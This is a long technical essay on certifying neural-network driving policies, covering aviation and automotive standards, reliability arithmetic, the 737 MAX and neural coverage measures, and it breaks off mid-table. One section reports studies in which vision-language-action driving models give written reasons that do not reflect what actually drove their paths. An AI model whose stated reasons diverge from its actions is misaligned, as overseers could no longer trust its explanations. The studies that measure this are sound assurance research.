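# Certifying learned driving systems through process evidence and coverage testing

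## What a learned driving policy is and what certification asks of it

A learned driving policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data into a planned path or into commands for the steering, brakes and accelerator. Engineers give it recorded driving to imitate, or let it practise in simulation, rather than writing its rules themselves. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs are close to what the engineers want.

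Certification is a judgement, made before a system goes into use, that its risk is acceptable. It does not require proof that the system is free of errors. ISO 26262, the main International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for safety-related car electronics, defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk" (quoted in Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). Most of the difficulty is deciding what evidence would justify that judgement.

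### Process evidence and product evidence

Suppose a factory sells tinned soup. It can show an inspector a log of each batch's cooking temperature and time, which is process evidence. It can also open a sample of tins and test the contents for bacteria, which is product evidence. The log is useful evidence only because food scientists know how heat and time kill bacteria.

For software, process evidence means records of how a team developed, reviewed and tested the program, and who did each job. Product evidence concerns the finished program, such as test results, proofs and crash rates. Software safety standards rely heavily on process evidence. Salay and Czarnecki summarize the approach of ISO 26262 as one principle: if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. The principle assumes that careful work leads to few dangerous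 faults and, as they point out, does not centre on measuring the error rate. A large part of the problem with learned policies is that this assumption may not hold when training produces the software.

A hazard is an event or state of the system that could lead to a crash, such as following the car ahead too closely. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe, likely and controllable it is, and this rating determines an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from ASIL A for the lowest risk to ASIL D for the highest. A specification states what the software must do for every input in a defined range.

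For an automated car, the range comes from the operational design domain, or ODD. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, describes it as the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, including restrictions on place, weather and time of day. Guidance from the University of York adds that a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a driver. A safety case gathers all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

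### Three ways to build the driver

The older design is a chain of separate modules, some learned and some hand-written. A perception module finds the objects around the car, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planner chooses a path, and a controller follows it. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit this arrangement with a "relatively interpretable failure surface". An assessor can read the hand-written code, test each module against its own objective, and inspect what passes between modules. If the car drives at a cyclist, the assessor should be able to tell from the logs whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner had the cyclist's position and chose a bad path. But perception may score well on detection measures that matter little for planning, and the planner never receives information that the interface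 discards. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) adds that errors accumulate from one module to the next.

In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole path from sensor input to driving output for the final driving task. Early versions mapped camera images straight to steering commands. Most current ones have more internal structure, and Guan and colleagues warn against reading "end-to-end" as "without structure". UniAD, an influential research system, still has recognisable parts for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers organised all of them around the planning objective.

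An assessor can examine the training data, run the network on chosen inputs and, in systems like UniAD, look at intermediate outputs such as a map of detected objects. But the assessor cannot assume that the planned path depends on that map as it would in a hand-written planner. The network may mark a cyclist correctly on the map but steer based on something else in the image.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes driving systems built on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in sensor data and instructions in ordinary language, and output driving actions and written explanations. Some use a single model for everything. Others, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls dual-system designs, use a vision-language model to guide a separate, faster driving module, so a certifier can at least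 examine the interface between the two.

Language gives an assessor one more output to read, but it also greatly widens the range of inputs, since a passenger can ask for anything. Yu and colleagues give the example of a car that obeys an instruction to reverse without checking what is behind it. Their safety case for SimLingo, a research VLA, therefore needs to claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. A safety case for a conventional system would need neither claim.

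### No complete specification and no readable reasons

Salay and Czarnecki identify two obstacles to applying the usual method to learned software. One is that nobody can write a complete specification for many of its tasks. Their example is recognising a pedestrian. A specification might start with an upright human figure on foot, but it would also have to include a wheelchair user, a child crouching behind a ball and someone half out of a parked car, and exclude a life-sized advertisement at a bus stop. People learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part. Engineers turned to machine learning for this reason, so more diligence would not produce the missing specification.

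Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not a specification. A specification covers every case in its range, possibly infinitely many, while a training set covers only the cases it contains, and nothing guarantees that those represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain few of them. The model may rely on incidental details of the training data, and conditions after release may come to differ from those in the data. Training also doesn't count as checking, because fitting a model to its examples shows, at most, that it fits those examples.

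"Drive safely" is harder still, because much of it concerns things that are not yet happening. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving models, describes a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked vehicle on the right shoulder. The light is "active" because the car would behave differently without it. The pedestrian is "dormant", meaning irrelevant to the car's present motion but able to become relevant through a single physically possible move within half a second. The parked vehicle is a "distractor" because it has no plausible way to influence the car. These definitions are unusually exact, but they determine only which objects matter, not how much the car should slow down for a pedestrian who might step out or how much delay to the traffic behind is acceptable in return.

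The other obstacle is that a reviewer cannot read a network's reasoning from its weights. In some kinds of model, the parts stand for things people recognise, such as the node labelled "precipitation type" in Salay and Czarnecki's example of a weather model. A neural network spreads what it has learned across numerical weights, so reviewers cannot carry out the line-by-line inspection on which conventional software assurance depends.

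Each obstacle makes the other worse. A reviewer who could read the logic could spot bad reasoning about pedestrians without a written specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is, and testers could check the behaviour without reading the logic if they had a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that either obstacle alone prevents the use of at least half of ISO 26262's verification methods. They were considering single components trained on labelled examples. In an end-to-end system, the same difficulty extends from recognising pedestrians to the entire driving task.

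### Why a written explanation does not settle the matter

Many VLAs write down reasons before they produce a path, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. An assessor can read these reasons, but they may not have influenced the path, even if both are sensible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which improves driving performance, from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects how the model actually reached its decision. An assessor who wants an explanation of the decision needs faithful reasoning.

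A policy's architecture sometimes shows whether its path depends on the text it generates. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that produce both text and path from the same visual features, without the path explicitly depending on the text. Where the path could depend on the text, the direct test is to change only the text and see what the car does.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Uber AV Labs in *VLADriveBench*. One of their models was ORION, whose written intentions matched its speed changes better than those of the other two models they examined. They took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. At 81.9% of steps, the model then planned to cover less ground over the next three seconds, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same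 effect, with shorter plans at 81.4% of steps and an average reduction of 0.429 metres. Replacing the passage with the word "depicts", repeated many times, nearly doubled the average reduction, to 0.846 metres. ORION's text therefore influences its driving, but the effect does not seem to depend on what the text means.

Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA from the chipmaker Nvidia, behaved differently. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead when the road was empty, the vehicle braked, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than in the undisturbed run. They call this text strongly causal. They caution that they tested the model in a simulator, while Nvidia had trained it on real-world data. The unfamiliar images probably weakened its vision, so they treat the size of the effect as an upper bound.

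Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the same model on recordings of real driving. They rewrote its stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much its path changed. After they subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase causes, the most effective rewrite changed the path only 19.46% as much as blanking the cameras did.

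They also compared the text and paths without editing either. Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right in 155 scenes, and its path ended on that side in 71 of them, slightly worse than chance. This may overstate the mismatch, because the comparison uses only the path's endpoint, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right could well finish to the right of where it started. The path of another model, AutoVLA, matched the direction in its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, yet deleting the text moved the path more than changing the text's meaning did.

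The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Alpamayo's text probably does steer the car, strongly when the cameras show an empty, unfamiliar road and weakly when they show a real street full of other information. An assessor can easily check whether text and action agree, but agreement is poor evidence that the text caused the action. In both ORION and AutoVLA, text and action agreed, but there was little sign that the meaning of the words mattered.

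Tests that change the scene instead of the text have had mixed results. When Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that a model had named as its reason, the new text stopped citing that object, so the text does respond to what the cameras show. But the new path did not always carry out the manoeuvre in the new text. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models changed their decisions about equally often whether the researchers masked an object that mattered or one that did not, while people changed theirs only when the object mattered. Across the models that Chembu and colleagues tested, skill at answering questions about causes did not correlate with accuracy in adjusting the path. Developers can improve faithfulness through training. Gammelli and Pavone's method scored 4% and 18% higher on their measure of faithfulness than two other training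 methods. For now, an assessor would do better to treat the text as another output to test than as an account of why the car did what it did.

### The standards, and the question they leave open

Four documents supply most of the framework for cars.

- **ISO 26262** deals with malfunctions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), the part on software, expressly leaves out how well a system performs when nothing has broken.
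- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, as when a sound camera and bug-free software fail to make out a pedestrian in low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) names machine learning as a case where this matters particularly.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts both of those standards to AI components in vehicles.
- **UL 4600**, from the American standards organisation UL, lists the topics that a safety case for a fully autonomous product must address. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk.

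The set of standards is still changing. In October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft revision of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as change management.

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO writes that AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that it is impossible to set detailed process or product requirements that would reduce the risk enough. Each project therefore has to build its own argument that the risk is low enough.

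The most obvious evidence for certifying a learned driving policy would be a complete specification to check it against and reasons that a reviewer could read, but neither is available. Which kinds of evidence can replace a full explanation? Aviation has the longest experience of certifying critical software through disciplined records and coverage targets, but its aircraft fly in managed airspace with trained crews, so the answer may be different for open roads.

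## How development records stand in for measured reliability

Aviation regulators set the target rate of catastrophic failures so low that testing cannot show that software meets it. Certifiers accept development records instead, and researchers first explained clearly in the late 1990s why such records might be good evidence.

### The target of one in a billion

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Regulators require it to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Their guidance translates this into a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

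In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) explains the figure with a model fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours altogether. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures, making 100 failure conditions. If none of them is to occur in 10⁷ hours, each can have a rate of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Accident history leads to the same number. The generation of aircraft before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Dividing that tenth, 10⁻⁷ per hour, among the 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

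A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less excessive than it may sound. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a system fails at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Modern fleets are much larger, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

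### Why testing cannot confirm it

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a direct test would take for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

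A tester could instead run the system for as long as possible and hope to see no failures. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much confidence a failure-free run would justify. If the tester knows nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of another thousand is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. The tester would need a billion failure-free hours, or a little over 114,000 years, to have even odds of another billion.

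Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs in an experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

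Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can simulate far more operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether the method for judging the program's answers is right.

Their earlier calculation also shows that anyone who is confident of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate after a feasible test must have been nearly that confident before the test. In practice, most of that prior confidence has to come from how the engineers developed the software.

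### What DO-178B asks for instead

Regulators accept compliance with DO-178B or its successor, DO-178C, in place of a measured failure rate for aircraft software. RTCA, an American advisory body, published DO-178B in 1992. Safety engineers first work out how badly the failure of a software function would affect the aircraft. That severity determines which of five levels, aviation's version of integrity levels, applies to the software, and the level determines how many of the document's objectives the developers must meet. The objective counts below come from Brosgol and Comar (2010), in *DO-178C*, and the target rates from Rushby.

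| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Target rate for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ | 66 | 25 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 65 | 14 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 57 | 2 |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | none given | 28 | 2 |
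| E | None | none given | 0 | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern tracing. Engineers refine high-level requirements into detailed ones and then write code, and reviewers check each stage against the one before. Reviewers must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that deal with it, which shows that nothing is missing. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement, which shows that no code is there without a reason.

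Testing adds a second check on the same links. Testers derive tests from the requirements rather than the code, then measure which parts of the code those tests run. If some code never ran, the team may have missed a requirement or a test, or the code may serve no purpose and need to be removed. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a stricter measure of structural coverage.

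Someone outside the development team must check any objective that requires independence. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also relies on Designated Engineering Representatives, whom it approves but manufacturers employ. They follow a project from the inside and hold formal reviews at set stages. Rushby defends this arrangement, which may look like a company inspecting itself, by arguing that insiders may know the system better than an outside reviewer could and that using them puts more people on the job.

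DO-178C, published in January 2012, keeps DO-178B's approach and adds supplements on newer techniques, including mathematical proof. Some specialists had wanted a bigger change. In a 2005 message to the revision committee, quoted by Brosgol and Comar, the British software engineer Martyn Thomas called the link between a development process and the properties of the resulting system "simply too weak to justify any confidence". The committee chose a light revision, partly because it believed that DO-178B worked.

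### Why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures

Rushby finds it puzzling that the targets are failure rates but the objectives concern correctness, and a more critical function has to meet more of them. Level A's target rate is a hundred times lower than Level B's, yet Level A adds only one objective, MC/DC, and requires independence for 11 more objectives than Level B does. It is unclear why these additions should make failures a hundred times rarer. In a 2006 talk that Brosgol and Comar quote, Rushby said of this approach that since we can't demonstrate how well we've done, "we'll show how hard we've tried".

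Bertolino and Strigini (1998) argue in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that careful development is poor evidence that software fails at some particular low rate, but better evidence that it has no dangerous faults at all. Bev Littlewood developed the same idea. Rushby calls software without dangerous faults "perfect", meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection is a stronger property than correctness, because a program that does what its written requirements specify is correct, but it is perfect only if it does what those requirements should have specified.

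Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but an assessor can give a probability that it is. The chance of failure then has two parts:

P(failure) = P(failure given perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure given imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first part is zero. If the assessor can defend upper limits for the two probabilities in the second part, their product limits the chance of failure:

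P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect)

This solves the puzzle, at least in principle, because better development makes a dangerous fault less likely, which lowers P(imperfect) and therefore the chance of failure. Rushby admits that the sketch is simplified. P(imperfect) is a degree of belief about one program, while the other term is a frequency of failure in use, so multiplying them needs a justification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, treat the problem in full for a complex system running alongside a much simpler one.

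A claim of perfection is particularly valuable over long periods. Bertolino and Strigini consider a flight-critical system on 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights. It would be very hard to show through testing that the system fails only once in ten million flights, and even then the fleet would have about a 70% chance of no failures in that time. If an assessor is 90% confident that the system is perfect, the chance is at least 90%, however long the fleet flies.

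Different industries put very different numbers into the formula. Nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, so they set P(imperfect) to 1. They then require enough random testing to show, typically, that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor needs it, which gives a bound of 1 × 10⁻³. If they accepted development records as grounds for lowering P(imperfect) to 0.1, a much smaller test showing a failure rate of 10⁻² would give the same bound.

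Aircraft certifiers instead assume that imperfect software will certainly fail, so P(failure given imperfect) is 1 and P(imperfect) must be 10⁻⁹. Taken literally, this means that only one in a billion programs developed to Level A has a dangerous fault. No track record could support such a claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a method has succeeded on all n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success on the next one is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh project still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing.

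Rushby doesn't believe the 10⁻⁹ figure either, because software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several lesser incidents, in systems with far fewer than 10⁹ hours of service. He thinks the real failure rate may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. Aircraft software also goes through extensive whole-aircraft testing, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B. That testing may keep P(failure given imperfect) below 10⁻³. If so, Level A development would achieve a P(imperfect) of only about 10⁻⁴, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷.

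This rough estimate seems more believable than the official reading. It suggests that development records provide substantial evidence of reliability, though far too little to establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and that testing makes up part of the difference.

### How much the aviation record proves

In 2011 Rushby wrote that nobody had ascribed an aircraft crash in passenger service to software error. This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for DO-178B in particular. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) explains that at this level of quality nobody expects to find faults in the finished software or to see it fail in service. A better standard would therefore not visibly reduce failures, and a slightly worse one might look just as good for years.

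Other factors may also explain the record. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later standards. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally alike and change substantially only every 10 or 20 years, so standards committees can keep up even if they work slowly. A small number of experienced companies build the systems, and aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with them. Rushby suspected that the safety culture at these companies accounted for part of the good record, and worried about the growing use of subcontractors that did not share it.

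Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved a software function called MCAS. According to SRI International's *assurance cases*, Boeing added MCAS to satisfy a certification rule that the pull a pilot needs on the control column must not get lighter as the aircraft's nose rises relative to the oncoming air. On the MAX, lift from the engine casings made the pull lighter, so MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down.

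In each crash, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. They allowed a single sensor to trigger MCAS and were based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation.

The crashes fit a pattern Rushby had already described, in which essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. In his terms, MCAS was correct but not perfect. Because P(imperfect) in the formula includes faults in the requirements, the crashes count against the record, which can be called intact only if "software error" means a coding mistake.

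The 737 MAX was a revision of a 1960s design by one of the world's most experienced aircraft makers. Slow change and long experience probably make flying safer, but they did not keep a dangerous requirement out of this aircraft.

DO-178B seems to work best at making code match its requirements, but a learned driving policy has no complete set of requirements to match. The standard is weakest at helping developers decide what the software should do, which is also the hardest problem on open roads.

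### What the formula implies for a learned driving policy

Rushby applied the formula to conventional software. Extending it to a learned driving policy starts with asking whether such a policy could be perfect. A perfect policy would handle every situation in its operational design domain without causing a crash it should have avoided.

That is not a plausible claim. Bertolino and Strigini thought that claims of perfection could be reasonable for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a specific kind of failure that a proof has ruled out. A driving network with billions of weights is nothing like either. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, observe that AI systems do fail in operation and that engineers cannot prove the design of their learned parts correct. P(imperfect) is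 therefore 1, for all practical purposes, and the formula becomes:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure given imperfect)

The upper limit on the chance of failure is now just the failure rate, so the case depends entirely on establishing that rate. More development records cannot lower the limit by making perfection more likely, which is how they were justified in aviation.

If an assessor disagreed and gave perfection some small chance, the first relevant failure would reduce that probability to zero, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) show in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They see this as realistic, because engineers normally respond to a failure by taking the product out of service, fixing the fault, and arguing afresh for what is in effect a new product. A learned policy may have no single fault to find. Engineers can retrain it until it handles the situation that caused a crash,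 but this gives little reason to think that no other dangerous situations remain.

Nuclear regulators already set P(imperfect) to 1 and still approve software. But a reactor may need its protection system only about twice a year, or 60 times in 30 years. Bertolino and Strigini calculate that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻³ per demand has a 94% chance of working every time. They also consider a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Over those three billion trips, the chance of no failures is only 5%, even at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per trip.

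Road authorities could reasonably accept some failures, since human drivers crash too. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about robotic surgery in 1993, that a moderately dependable machine may still reduce risk where people already make many mistakes. A target based on human drivers would bring the required failure rate closer to what testing can measure, though testing may still require a very large number of miles.

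An assessor may claim only that a policy is nearly perfect, meaning that the software's failure rate is probably below some tiny value rather than exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness", and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply a similar idea to systems with two channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

The idea is sound, but it loses much of what made perfection useful. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a policy causes no more than one fatal crash in 10¹⁰ miles, but thinks the rate could otherwise be as high as one in 10⁷. The first possibility adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to the expected rate per mile and the second adds 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸, so nearly all the risk comes from the 10% doubt. The guarantee also no longer holds indefinitely, because even a tiny failure rate adds up over billions of trips, as the car example shows.

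The 90% confidence also needs a source. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be free of safety faults. Much of the confidence in their scheme could come from simple safety subsystems around the learned policy, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to build these without machine learning and verify them by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend this shift from "safe AI" to "safe use of AI" in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. A claim of near-perfection might then work for the car as a whole, but the development records behind it would mainly cover the simple subsystem.

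Good development very likely lowers the failure rate. A team that removes mislabelled pedestrians from its training data and reviews its near misses should end up with a safer policy than one that does neither, but it is hard to know how much safer. Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for concluding that a given set of precautions achieves a failure rate below a given threshold. Even knowing how many faults a program has would not be enough to determine its failure rate, since some faults cause trouble every day and others once in thousands of years.

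Developers of machine-learned policies can train many versions, change one step in the process each time and measure the effect on errors. This is an advantage over conventional software teams, which rarely get to repeat a project. Over time, such experiments could show how much a step such as cleaning the data reduces errors. They would work best for errors common enough to count, however, and a step that halves the number of clumsy lane changes may have no effect on how often a fatal mistake occurs if it happens only once in a hundred million miles.

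Process evidence would still be important for making the measurements trustworthy. A low crash rate in testing means little if the test scenarios were also in the training data, if engineers dropped the bad runs, or if the policy in the customer's car is not the one they tested. DO-178B has six objectives for configuration management, which means recording exactly which version of everything a team built and tested. All six apply at every level from A to D, while most other parts of the document have fewer objectives for less critical software.

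## Code inspection and coverage tests applied to a neural network

ISO 26262 calls for code reviews and coverage measurements similar to those used for aircraft software. A learned driving policy also runs on code, but an engineer could read every line and still not know how the car will behave at a junction.

### How much of the car standard still applies

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists 83 methods for developers. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of its verification and testing methods would still work without a complete specification, or without an implementation that people can read. Verification here means checking each stage of development against the one before, mostly by reading or analysing it, while testing means running the software.

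The standard recommends some methods more strongly than others, depending on the ASIL. Salay and Czarnecki gave each method a weight, R, of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it only recommends it. They set C to 1 if the method would still work and 0 if it would not. The score for each ASIL is then:

score = sum of (C × R) / sum of R

Suppose the standard highly recommends two methods and recommends a third. If only one of the highly recommended methods still works, the score is 2 / (2 + 2 + 1), or 40%. The scores for the four ASILs differed very little, and these are the averages:

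| | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testing works almost as well when nobody can read the implementation, because it depends on inputs and outputs. Verification, however, can no longer include manual inspection, and even an automated analysis often needs someone who understands the code to interpret the results.

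A learned driving policy has both problems, a case Salay and Czarnecki did not score. But a method that still applies when both problems are present must also apply when only one is. The score for such a policy therefore cannot be higher than the smaller figure in each column, 26% for verification and 52% for testing.

The audit covered the first edition of the standard, from 2011. ISO published a second edition of Part 6 in 2018 and added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI components, in 2024, so the exact percentages describe an outdated text. The pattern is probably more durable, because it depends more on what people need in order to inspect or test something than on the standard's wording.

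An earlier audit, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), gives examples from the 34 techniques for individual software units. Testing values at the edges of the permitted range works on a network unchanged. Fault injection, which means deliberately damaging the software to see how it responds, works if engineers break connections or change weights at random. About 40% of the techniques did not apply at all, including the rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no equivalent in a trained model.

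Both audits assume that engineers use machine learning only for single components of a hand-designed system. The 2017 audit recommends that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning, because an end-to-end network has no stable parts to assess. An assessor might find a group of neurons that seems to detect lanes, but retraining on slightly different data could rearrange the network, and the assessor would have to start again. Conventional inspection is still useful for the software around the network. For example, if a network's connections change at random while the car is moving, the fault is in the program that runs the network.

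The 97% score for testing does not reflect two difficulties. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 treats every failed test as serious, at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate errors on inputs they know about. A trained network, however, normally gets some of its test cases wrong. The score also depends on counting code coverage measures as usable. About 26 of the 83 methods concern testing, and five of these are coverage measures, so excluding them would have pushed the score well below 97%. According to the audit, these measures do not apply directly to a network, but newer ones designed for networks could serve the same purpose.

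### What MC/DC is for

The strictest coverage measure in both ISO 26262 and DO-178C is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose a car should brake if automatic braking is on (A) and either the radar (B) or the camera (C) detects an obstacle. A programmer writes this decision as "A and (B or C)". Each condition can be true or false, which makes eight combinations. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay the same, and four tests are enough:

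| Test | A: braking on | B: radar detects obstacle | C: camera detects obstacle | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and produce different outcomes. The same is true of TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and of TFF and TFT, which differ only in C.

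Weaker measures can miss mistakes that MC/DC catches. Branch coverage, for example, requires only that the tests produce both outcomes, which TTF and FTF do. If the programmer had forgotten the camera and written "A and B", the car would still pass both of those tests, but it would fail TFT, where it should brake and doesn't. MC/DC also usually needs only 21 tests for a decision with 20 conditions, which has more than a million combinations.

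Rushby suggests that MC/DC has three purposes. The obvious one is to make tests thorough. It also forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements reach every branch only if the requirements distinguish the same cases as the code. Finally, it exposes code that seems unreachable. Experience has shown that such code sometimes runs in situations the requirements did not anticipate, and then does something unintended.

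These purposes matter because DO-178B lets a manufacturer replace some required methods with others that satisfy the same intent, but mostly doesn't state that intent. Rushby warns that a substitute for MC/DC that only made tests thorough could weaken the standard. A coverage measure for neural networks would be a substitute for MC/DC, so an assessor should judge it against all three purposes.

### Why full code coverage is easy with a network

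A neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds the results. In the most common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is negative. The same few lines of code do this for every neuron, so almost any input runs every line. The only branch is the check for a negative total, and one camera image will usually produce thousands of negative totals and thousands of positive ones.

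*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 neural networks, three of which predicted a steering angle from a camera image. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in all 15, and a single input was enough for most of them. Full code coverage therefore doesn't show that a steering network has been thoroughly tested.

Two networks can run identical code and drive completely differently because their weights differ. Ten photographs would probably give full code coverage even before training, when the weights are random and the network cannot drive. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) works on conventional software because programmers write a program's distinctions as branches, but a network makes its distinctions through its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

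### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. It is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

If a picture of a red car activates five neurons in a network of eight, it gives 62.5% coverage. This measure distinguishes small test suites from large ones. The ten images that ran all the code in the steering networks activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the networks' neurons, where a neuron counted as active if its output, scaled from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75.

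But the coverage figure depends heavily on the developer's choices. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured 78% coverage in a steering network of the same design with an activation threshold of zero, and 0.7% with a threshold of 0.75. They also counted 82,669 neurons in a network where Pei and colleagues had counted 1,560, probably because one team counted each image filter once and the other counted it at every position in the image. An assessor would have to fix both the threshold and the counting method before setting a meaningful coverage target.

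*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) follows MC/DC more closely. It treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron is "on" if its total is zero or more and "off" otherwise. The paper's main measure, sign-sign coverage, applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. To cover a pair, testers need two inputs such that changing from one to the other switches both neurons but no other neuron in the earlier layer.

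The paper illustrates this with a tiny network. Three of its neurons, P, Q and R, feed a fourth neuron, S, whose total is 2P − 7Q + R, where any negative value of P, Q or R counts as zero.

| Input | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, on | 0, on | −0.1, off | 0.8, on |
| (0, −1) | −1, off | 2, on | −1, off | −14, off |

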